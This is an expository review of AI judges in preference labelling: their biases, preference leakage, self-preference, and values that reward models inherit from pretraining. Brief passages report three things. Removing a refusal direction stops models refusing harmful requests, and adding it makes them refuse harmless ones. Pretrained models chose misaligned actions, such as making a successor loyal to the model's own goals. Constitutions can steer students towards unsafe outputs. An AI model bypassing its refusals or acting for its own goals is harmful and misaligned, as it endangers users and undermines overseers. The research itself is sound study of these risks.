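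For people and for each judge, Hou and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the influence of a feature from the influence of the groups a pair belongs to. In simplified form:

log[P(A wins)/P(B wins)] = b₁ × (difference in citation diversity) + b₂ × (difference in citation count) + … + u

The b terms are fixed effects, the average influence of each feature over the whole dataset. The u term stands for random effects, which adjust for the models that wrote the answers, the type of question and its subject. If a model that cites many papers wins often because it reasons well, its adjustment can absorb those wins, so the regression doesn't attribute them to the citations. The full version also lets the influence of a feature vary between groups.

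Citation diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. Four citations to a single paper score 0, and one citation to each of four papers scores 2. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation:

| Labeller | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Unique content |
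|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

Here "n.s." marks effects that are not statistically significant. Unique content is the share of an answer that the other answer doesn't cover.

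People preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. All four judges gave diversity and unique content more weight than people did. The three general models also favored longer answers, though length had no reliable effect on people's choices. The fourth, Skywork-Critic, was not influenced by length but penalized high citation counts more than three times as heavily as people did.

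Even if Gemma and Skywork-Critic agreed with people equally often, a student model trained on Gemma's labels would probably learn to write longer answers, while one trained on Skywork-Critic's would learn to cite less.

Dataset builders can't count on instructions to remove such a preference. When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence their evaluation, between 97% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Whoever wrote that instruction therefore had very little causal influence on the labels.

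In a second dataset, ResearchQA, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people, about twice the largest effect for any judge. Whether AI judges reward length more than people do therefore depends on the data. However, ResearchQA has only 169 usable pairs, and all of them compare GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the regression can't easily separate length from other differences between the two models' answers. People also penalized answers by 10.1 points when their citations didn't match their reference lists, while the judges showed no comparable penalty.

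Hou and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. In a further test, they corrupted the reference list of one response and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or inserting wrong years reduced the judges' preference for that response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But wrong years in the past reduced it more than impossible years in the future, and swapping web addresses between references reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges respond to altered references, but this test doesn't establish that they check whether a citation is valid. Unlike the human labellers, they had no access to the sources.

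### Recovering principles from labels

A regression can test only the features that researchers think of including. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model propose the features. Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces labels, while their method starts with labels and looks for a short constitution that would let a judge reproduce as many of them as possible. It works as follows:

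1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random.
3. A model applies every remaining principle to every pair. It picks the response that the principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
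4. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong.

The ranking depends on how often a principle applies and how accurate it is. AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, includes 648 pairs of responses labelled by people. The principle of choosing the overly long response applied to 80.4% of the pairs but matched the human label in only 52.2% of those, giving about 23 more matches than mismatches. Choosing the numbered list applied to just 12.2% of the pairs but matched the label in 73.4% of those, giving about 37 more matches than mismatches.

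To test the whole method, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in AlpacaEval, so that the worse response counted as better. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels it hadn't seen. With the same principles, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. The effect of a written principle on the labels can therefore depend on the judge's ability to follow it when it conflicts with the judge's training.

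The principle of choosing the overly long response matched 57–58% of the human labels it applied to in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Choosing the vaguer response matched only 26–27%, so people usually rejected vagueness. Choosing the response that put neutrality above information matched 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to MultiPref, a dataset in which human experts, human non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all labelled the same pairs. An AI model marked which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, and they compared those marks with the labels. Their measure, strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait.

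| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

All the labellers tended to choose responses with these traits, and GPT-4 Turbo did so most. But its preference for verbose responses was nearly the same as the non-experts', and the larger gap was between the non-experts and the experts. Replacing non-expert raters with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have barely changed how strongly the labels favoured long responses.

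A principle can predict labels without having caused them. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, and the more accurate response is also the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. "Choose the longer response" then reproduces 80 of the rater's labels, although length played no part in any decision. Different constitutions may also reproduce the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn against treating a recovered constitution as an account of anyone's reasoning. The correlation still matters because a reward model trained on those labels may learn to reward length.

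### Judges and online votes

People also show what they like outside labelling tasks, for example by voting on answers online. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit for *Too Good to Be Real?*. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level. A language model scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (striking or memorable wording).

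When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, votes rose with affect and expression but had a weak negative relation to logic. A classifier trained to distinguish vote levels in the models' answers did no better than chance on real ones.

This "AI preference" is a pattern in what models write, not an AI label. The study also tested judging by having AI judges rank four real answers to the same question. The average correlation between a judge's ranking and the votes was 0.18 for Claude, about zero for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. The judges put the most popular answer first in only 8–16% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This may reflect an aversion to popular answers, or it may be because ties counted as misses, since the published median correlations are possible only if the judges often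 gave tied scores.

Votes are a poor stand-in for preference labels. An answer may get more votes because it appeared early or its author has many followers, and ranking answers within a question doesn't remove these advantages. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signs of engagement rather than direct measurements of preference.

Their human evaluation supports this caution. They showed 100 people a model's answer beside a real one and asked which they would like or endorse. The majority favoured the model's answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although it seemed more human in only 6.7%. When the researchers masked and rewrote the over-explained passages, preference for the model's answer rose to 67.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The participants' task was much like a labeller's, and they often chose the kind of answer that tends to do badly in votes. A judge that disagrees with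 votes may therefore still match the labels people would give.

### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also reward a response for resembling its own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an indirect form of this, in which the judge evaluates a student model trained on answers from a teacher model related to the judge. The paper counts the judge and teacher as related if they are the same model, if one was made by training the other further or by training on the other's outputs, or if both belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT.

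In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The student models were separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which had only been pretrained, and each copy was trained to imitate one teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another on two tests of chat quality, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

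Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of teacher i's student when model j is the judge. The leakage score for two teachers i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)]/AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)]/AVG(j, i) }

where AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]/2, the student's average win rate under the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges but in only 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, so the first fraction is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The second fraction is also 20%, and so is the score. If one student is simply better, both judges should favour it, so a difference in quality alone doesn't produce leakage.

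The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1% and 1.7%. If every judge favoured its own student, leakage should appear in this last pairing too. The scores may be near zero because GPT-4o and Llama reward similar styles, which differ from the style Gemini rewards.

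Li and colleagues ran the remaining comparisons on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and teacher are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher inherits from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but student trained with DPO on the teacher's labels | 5.2% |

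The last row is the most relevant to preference labels. There, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then only labelled pairs of responses. The leakage was less than a quarter of what imitation produced, so the teacher's labels seem to have passed on much less of its taste than its written answers did.

Leakage increased steadily with the teacher's share of the training data. It was strongest in the smallest student models, which may pick up format and style more easily than substance. It was also stronger on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

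The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, and most did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained recognizable traces of the teacher. When a model later rewrote the answers to neutralize their style while keeping the content, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. So roughly half of this apparent favouritism came from a stylistic preference shared by the judge and the student's teacher.

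Self-preference in the narrower sense, a judge's preference for its own responses, is easy to overestimate. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to recognize the right answer and may choose its own response for that reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by measuring how often a judge chooses its own inferior answer over a better one, and how often it does so when its answer is replaced with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

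On a reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with this control, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval questions, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no such bias on these questions, while the 7, 14 and 32 billion versions showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points, possibly because confusion hides less of the effect in stronger judges.

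Newer studies disagree on whether AI judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 ranks, and the bias was largest in two GPT models that weren't the best at answering. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest unadjusted gap, but nearly every other judge also gave its work high scores. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on a coach for dental hygiene students, and none met their criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. That study was small and had no expert grades, so it could easily have missed a modest bias.

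### Where the biases probably come from

Human labels already show a preference for lists and other structure. It appears among MultiPref's experts and non-experts, in the Skywork labels, and among the people who compared GPT-4o's rewrites. AI judges may strengthen this preference.

People usually chose the longer response in MultiPref, but they usually rejected it when GPT-4o had only padded it out. Both results make sense if people like the extra content that longer answers normally contain. A model trained on their labels can still learn to reward length itself, a bias caused by the human labels even though it doesn't match what people want.

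A preference for vague responses seems more specific to models. Human raters in Chatbot Arena and PRISM strongly disfavour vagueness, and the Skywork labels don't appear to favour it either. A judge's preference for the style of related models is also specific to models, since human raters have no related models to favour. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how probable a judge finds a text. On that account, a judge rewards text that is familiar to it, even if no rater or writer of principles asked for that.

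It is still unclear why AI judges favour jargon, flattery and explicit reasoning. The Skywork labels do favour jargon, but only slightly. The AI judges chose flattering answers far more often than the people in the experiment did, but the raters who trained those judges may have rewarded flattery more than these people did. Finding the source of these preferences would require comparing two judges that differ only in the preference labels used to train them. Outsiders can't do this for the commercial models because they don't have the labels and can't retrain the models.

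## Values that come from pretraining

Some of a judge's preferences may predate any preference labels it was trained on. The main judge in Constitutional AI was not trained on such labels, and in Google's helpful-dialogue experiment the student learned from a judge that started as the same model. Both students still improved, although it seems odd that a model that can recognize bad responses needs training to stop writing them.

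Young (2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about right and wrong, such as ethics debates and rules for moderating websites. According to Young, the model stores what it learns from this text as directions in its internal representation, but these directions have little effect on what it writes by default. A constitution in the judge's prompt selects some of them, and training the student on the resulting labels makes those directions affect what it writes. If this is correct, AI labels carry values from the pretraining text, and the constitution's writers choose which ones.

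### Values as directions

As a language model processes a prompt and a response, it turns them into long lists of numbers. Young treats one such list, h, as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a value as a direction v in that space. The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the response lies along the direction. The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. The true safety of a response is S = ⟨h, v\*⟩ + ε. The direction v\* is the part of safety that the model represents, and ε is random noise for the part it doesn't.
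2. The log probability that the model writes a response is ⟨h, w⟩ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction w sums up what the model tends to write by default.
3. Under a constitution c, the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(⟨h₁, v_c⟩ − ⟨h₂, v_c⟩), where v_c is the direction that the constitution selects.

The third assumption is Bradley and Terry's formula with ⟨h, v_c⟩ as the hidden score, so Young can use the result behind DPO, with β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. After training on the judge's labels, the student therefore follows

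log π(y) = ⟨h, w + v_c/β⟩ + a term that depends only on the prompt

Training moves the writing direction from w towards v_c, and a weaker penalty allows a larger move. For small moves, average safety changes by about (1/β)⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩, where Σ describes how h varies across the responses the model writes. If h varies equally in every direction, the student becomes safer whenever v_c and v\* are less than 90° apart.

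Young gives an example in two dimensions. The safety direction is (1, 0), the writing direction is (0.1, 0.995), and the constitution selects (0.95, 0.31). With β = 1, the new writing direction is (1.05, 1.305). Rescaling it to length 1 gives a safety coordinate of 0.63, up from 0.1. If the constitution had selected (−0.8, 0.6), the safety coordinate would have fallen to −0.40, and the student would have favoured unsafe responses.

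### How much of the theory is assumed

The formulas above follow from the three assumptions, but Young's explanation of why a model can judge better than it writes needs further assumptions. Only a small fraction η of pretraining text concerns values, so Young reasons that w points only slightly towards v\*, with an inner product of about η. A constitution addresses values directly, so Young takes its inner product with v\* to be close to 1, which makes the gap between the two about 1 − η. Young assumes that the constitution is accurate and supports the link between η and w with intuition rather than a proof.

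The theorem requires only that ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩ be positive, so under these assumptions a constitution can improve the student even if it matches true values worse than the writing direction w does. According to Young's summary, RLAIF helps when the constitution's direction matches true values better than w does, so the gap also matters less than the summary suggests.

A further result limits how much a judge can improve safety. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model represents, and let σ_S be the standard deviation of safety. If the noise follows a bell curve, a perfect judge choosing between two random responses gains σ_S/√π in safety over a random choice. A judge with the best possible constitution gains only ρσ_S/√π. With ρ = 0.8, that judge misses a fifth of the possible gain, however many labels it produces. Young extends this result from pairs to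 trained models by "standard arguments" but doesn't give them.

If larger models have a higher ρ, they should make better judges. Lee and colleagues did find that smaller versions of PaLM 2 gave worse labels, but larger models also follow instructions better, which could explain this. Young expects AI labels to fail on matters that pretraining text covers poorly, including the norms of particular cultures and changes in values since the model was trained, and thinks human labels will still be needed there.

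Young also proves that harmful constitutions exist if pretraining has stored a direction opposed to safety and some prompt can select it. Both conditions are assumed, so the proof adds little to the two-dimensional example. Young's more practical worry is that a well-meant principle might select such a direction by accident. One of the examples is an instruction against being preachy, which resembles the changes Anthropic's researchers made to their own principles.

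The most doubtful assumption about whose preferences a label carries is that there is a single v\*. Young acknowledges that communities disagree about harm, and an appendix gives each value its own direction, an approach that works equally well for groups of people. Suppose two groups' ideas of safety are 60° apart in a plane, and h varies equally in every direction. A third of possible constitution directions then make the student better by both groups' standards, a third make it worse by both, and a third help one group at the other's expense. If the two groups' directions are exactly opposed, no constitution can satisfy both. Young concludes that choosing a constitution is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

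The theory also has trouble with preferences for a moderate amount of something. A response can be too short or too long, so no single direction corresponds to "better". The theory therefore doesn't cover length, one of the features on which AI judges and people most often differ.

### Evidence for the directions

Young ran no experiments but cites several findings that fit the theory. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. According to Young, the same direction exists in models that have only been pretrained. This is good evidence for a stored direction, but it covers only refusal.

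*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested whether several values share one structure. Che and Wu wrote requests that bring two values into conflict. A request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, for example, sets helpfulness against harmlessness. They gave each value a position on one shared axis inside the model. They then used the difference between two values' positions to predict how the model would resolve a conflict they had not used to fit the axis.

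Che and Wu measure accuracy as the chance that the prediction ranks a response that broke the stated priority above one that kept it, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages for five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and weaker when both values were protective, as with honesty and privacy. When they pushed Qwen 2.5 7B along the predicted directions, its responses shifted by an average of 42.8 points on an AI judge's scale, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

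Simple directions therefore seem to distinguish giving users what they ask for from protecting someone. They are worse at distinguishing one protective value from another, which many constitutions need a judge to do. All five models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

The theory also doesn't explain which direction a given text selects, and the wording of a principle is a poor guide. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each changed the model's behaviour on a larger set of 66. Similarity in the wording of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when applying the values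 predicted it much better (0.45). A person who writes a principle may therefore have little idea what else training on it will change.

### Love and freedom

If judges get values from pretraining, those built on different base models may have different values even when they learned from the same preference labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for such differences in reward models, called exhaustive token search. The reward model scores every possible response of one token, which is the word, fragment or symbol that a language model handles as a unit. This is feasible because models based on Google's Gemma 2 have only about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000.

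The researchers asked ten openly available reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one based on Llama favored variants of "freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently two models ranked tokens as answers.

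*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference more carefully by returning to ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The researchers used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "the greatest thing ever" and "the best thing of all time". Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too long, so for this comparison they scored nouns from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. The dictionary covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships with others ("friends", "love").

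When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43). If the ranks follow bell curves of equal width, a random rank from the family that favours a theme is higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

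These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.67 and 2.33 respectively. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

The pattern reversed under the prompts about the worst thing, where the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than the Gemma-based ones did. This helps to rule out the explanation that a model scores "love" highly only because the word is common or pleasant, since it would then do so under every prompt. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Words about care reversed in the same way, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between families under both kinds of prompt. For those three categories, the models may differ in how they score the words themselves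 and not in what they value.

### Reading a reward from two language models

A reward model starts as a language model, so the researchers looked for the same split in the language models. Their method uses the relation between rewards and probabilities that underlies DPO. If reinforcement learning with penalty strength β turns a model π₁ into π₂ by maximizing a reward r, then

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

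where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)] + c(x)

with c(x) = β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. This r is called the implicit reward. The formula works for any two models that give some probability to the same responses, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Such a reward always exists, so its existence is not evidence of anything. What is informative is which words it favours.

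In practice, the raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. An invented example shows the effect:

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
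|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 2% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| "Love" | 60% | 5% | −2.5 | −0.81 |
| Stray code fragment | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 11.5 | Almost 0 |

The weighted score no longer equals the implicit reward, but it picks out differences that would show in the models' answers. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original in the format used for training, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

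They then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of the 85,517 tokens the models shared, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

However, a ranking of first tokens gives only a rough picture of the answers a model would write, because many words take more than one token. The sixth-highest token on the Llama side was "Friend", a communion word, and the seventh was "Har", which might be the start of "Harmony".

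The evidence that the split begins in pretraining is narrower, because the models in these 21 comparisons were all instruction-tuned. Christian and colleagues compared only one pair of base versions, which have pretraining only: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared the probabilities the two models assigned to 82 nouns and found the same pattern, including the reversal under negative prompts.

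This fits Young's idea that models hold values before any preference training, but it doesn't test whether a constitution selects them. It also complicates the idea that a model's default writing barely reflects its values, because the probabilities of ordinary next words already differ here along a dimension of value. Young could reply that asking about the greatest thing ever brings out values much as a constitution does.

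### Training on the same labels

Because published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. They trained one pair on all of Skywork's roughly 77,000 preference labels, and others on samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 labels from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000.

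During training on Skywork, the two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "decision". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The final gap depended on the number of labels and very little on their source. About 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to reduce it.

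That number doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both others after training on more than 100,000 pairs. On Skywork, its gap didn't narrow and may have widened.

A large gap also remained in a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method keeps the layer that predicts the next word and penalizes changes that would damage the model's ability to write text, so the method itself may preserve the base model's values. The result therefore doesn't establish that 630,000 pairs would be too few with ordinary training. The researchers' own training changed only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might have moved its values further.

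### Why the labels change so little

These values may persist partly because most preference labels have little to do with them. If the two responses in a pair don't differ in how they weigh family against ambition, the label gives the reward model no information about how to weigh them, so the model keeps the weighting it started with.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found evidence for this in language models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on example answers, then on preference labels from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. During training, they asked the models questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' answers came from training on the example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, made Llama 3 3B's answers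 on immigration 38 percentage points more neutral.

The preference labels usually had much less effect, and the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets mostly took similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but not all of them seem to be. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods.

They then made 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed response. When the labels always favoured the supportive response, DPO made Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration 53 points more supportive. A form of reinforcement learning that penalises moving away from the starting model barely changed them. Labels can therefore carry values into a model if the responses differ in values and the training method allows a large enough change.

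Reward models inherit values from more than pretraining. Most of them, including those in the controlled experiment, start from an instruction-tuned model, so they also inherit the values in the example answers and any preference labels used to train that model.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found similar persistence using a test of tact. In one scenario, a baker asks someone how a cake tasted. The person thinks it deserves one star, and the model has to choose what they would say. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF using two methods, which gave eight combinations of model, dataset and method.

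Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback made both models more informative than HH-RLHF did, but Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever labels and method the researchers used. Reinforcement learning did bring all the models to about the same level on one measure, though, which was the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

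### Does the pretraining text cause the difference?

Gemma and Llama differ in size, design and vocabulary as well as in their pretraining text, so comparing them can't isolate the text's effect. Both of the small models compared before instruction-tuning also learned from other models' outputs as well as from human text. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 partly to imitate a larger model's predictions, a method called distillation. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2, Meta likewise used the outputs of the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as targets when pretraining the 1B and 3B models. If any of those larger models had already learned from preference labels, their raters could have indirectly influenced a model that is supposed to have had only pretraining.

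*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that text can cause such differences. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models a choice between two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most discussion of AI, the rate fell to 31%. When they kept that discussion and added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the text, the rate fell to 9%.

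The effect carried over to questions the extra documents didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. It also persisted after both models received the same training on example answers and 270,000 preference pairs. After this training, with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one given the extra documents.

A small part of the pretraining text can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's choices. The experiment was about how an AI system should act, so it doesn't explain why Gemma favours "love". It also measured the models' own choices, not the labels they would give as judges. Other language models wrote the added documents, so the values in them came from the researchers' instructions and those models, not from ordinary web authors.

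### Disagreement among models trained on human text

Gemma and Llama rank human values differently, although both learned largely from human text, directly or through larger models. This makes it hard to accept the description, sometimes given, of a judge that has only been pretrained as a summary of what humanity has written. The values a model learns from human text depend on which texts a developer collects, how often each appears and how the model learns from them. The few people who choose the mixture may therefore influence a label far more than any single author in it. If the difference between Gemma and Llama comes instead from their design or from accidents of training, it may not reflect anybody's preference.

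The disagreement may lie more in how much weight models give to values than in how they understand them. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of the 66 values looked in the internal activity of Olmo and Qwen models. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, so values that are close together in one model are usually close together in another. This evidence is only indirect, because the comparison didn't include Gemma or Llama.

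It is unclear how many preference labels these differences would change. Comparisons of assistant responses seldom depend on a single word, although Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in optimized responses of two and nine tokens. All ten reward models also did well on RewardBench, so they must agree on many ordinary pairs. A base model's values might, for example, add 0.3 points to one response's score. This raises the response's predicted chance of winning only from 88% to 91% if it was already two points ahead, but from 50% to 57% if the two responses were level, in which case the inherited preference determines which one the reward model ranks first.

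Evenly matched pairs are likely when a question has no agreed answer. For example, a user may ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. One response emphasizes the career and the other the family, and both are accurate and polite. People would disagree about which is better, so neither reward model would be wrong to favour either response. But a single reward model would tend to favour the same side each time, so its labels could show a consistent preference where people are divided.

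A prompted judge may behave differently from a reward model, because it receives written principles. An instruction to give family and career equal weight might remove the preference between them, at least in a judge that follows instructions well. A general instruction to choose the more helpful response would still leave the judge to weigh the two. Replacing a Llama-based judge with a Gemma-based one might then change labels on such questions, even if the builder kept the same constitution and both judges had learned from the same human labels.

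## Tests of whether a model's traits pass to models trained on its output

A difference between two AI judges affects users only if the student models trained on their labels also differ. Researchers test for this by training students on different models' output and comparing the results.

Two studies from 2024 suggested that a student's gains depend heavily on which model gives the feedback. One of them, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), examined a procedure common at the time, in which a student first imitated GPT-3.5's answers and then learned from GPT-4's preference labels through DPO. The labels could raise the student's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But students that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well as or better than students trained with the full procedure, and when GPT-4 supplied both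 the answers and the labels, the labels added little. Sharma and colleagues concluded that nearly all the gain from RLAIF had come from using a judge stronger than the teacher. However, GPT-4 also graded the finished students, and judges tend to favour students of related teachers, so the test may have overstated the benefit of imitating GPT-4.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built three smaller versions of UltraFeedback, with responses from the strongest, middling or weakest of its models. GPT-4's scores decided the labels in all three. Models trained on these versions averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 on eleven tests. Ivison and colleagues inferred that GPT-4's labels matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. This inference is shaky because the starting model had already scored 56.8, so training on any of the three versions made little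 difference, and they never changed the judge. Melikidze and colleagues have since got their best DPO results from pairs labelled by model size alone.

Both studies measured how well the students performed. To find out whether students also take on opinions, researchers need training data that expresses known opinions.

### A known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built such data from the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They put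 half of the questions into the training data, each in 25 wordings, and kept the other half to test whether a leaning would spread to new questions.

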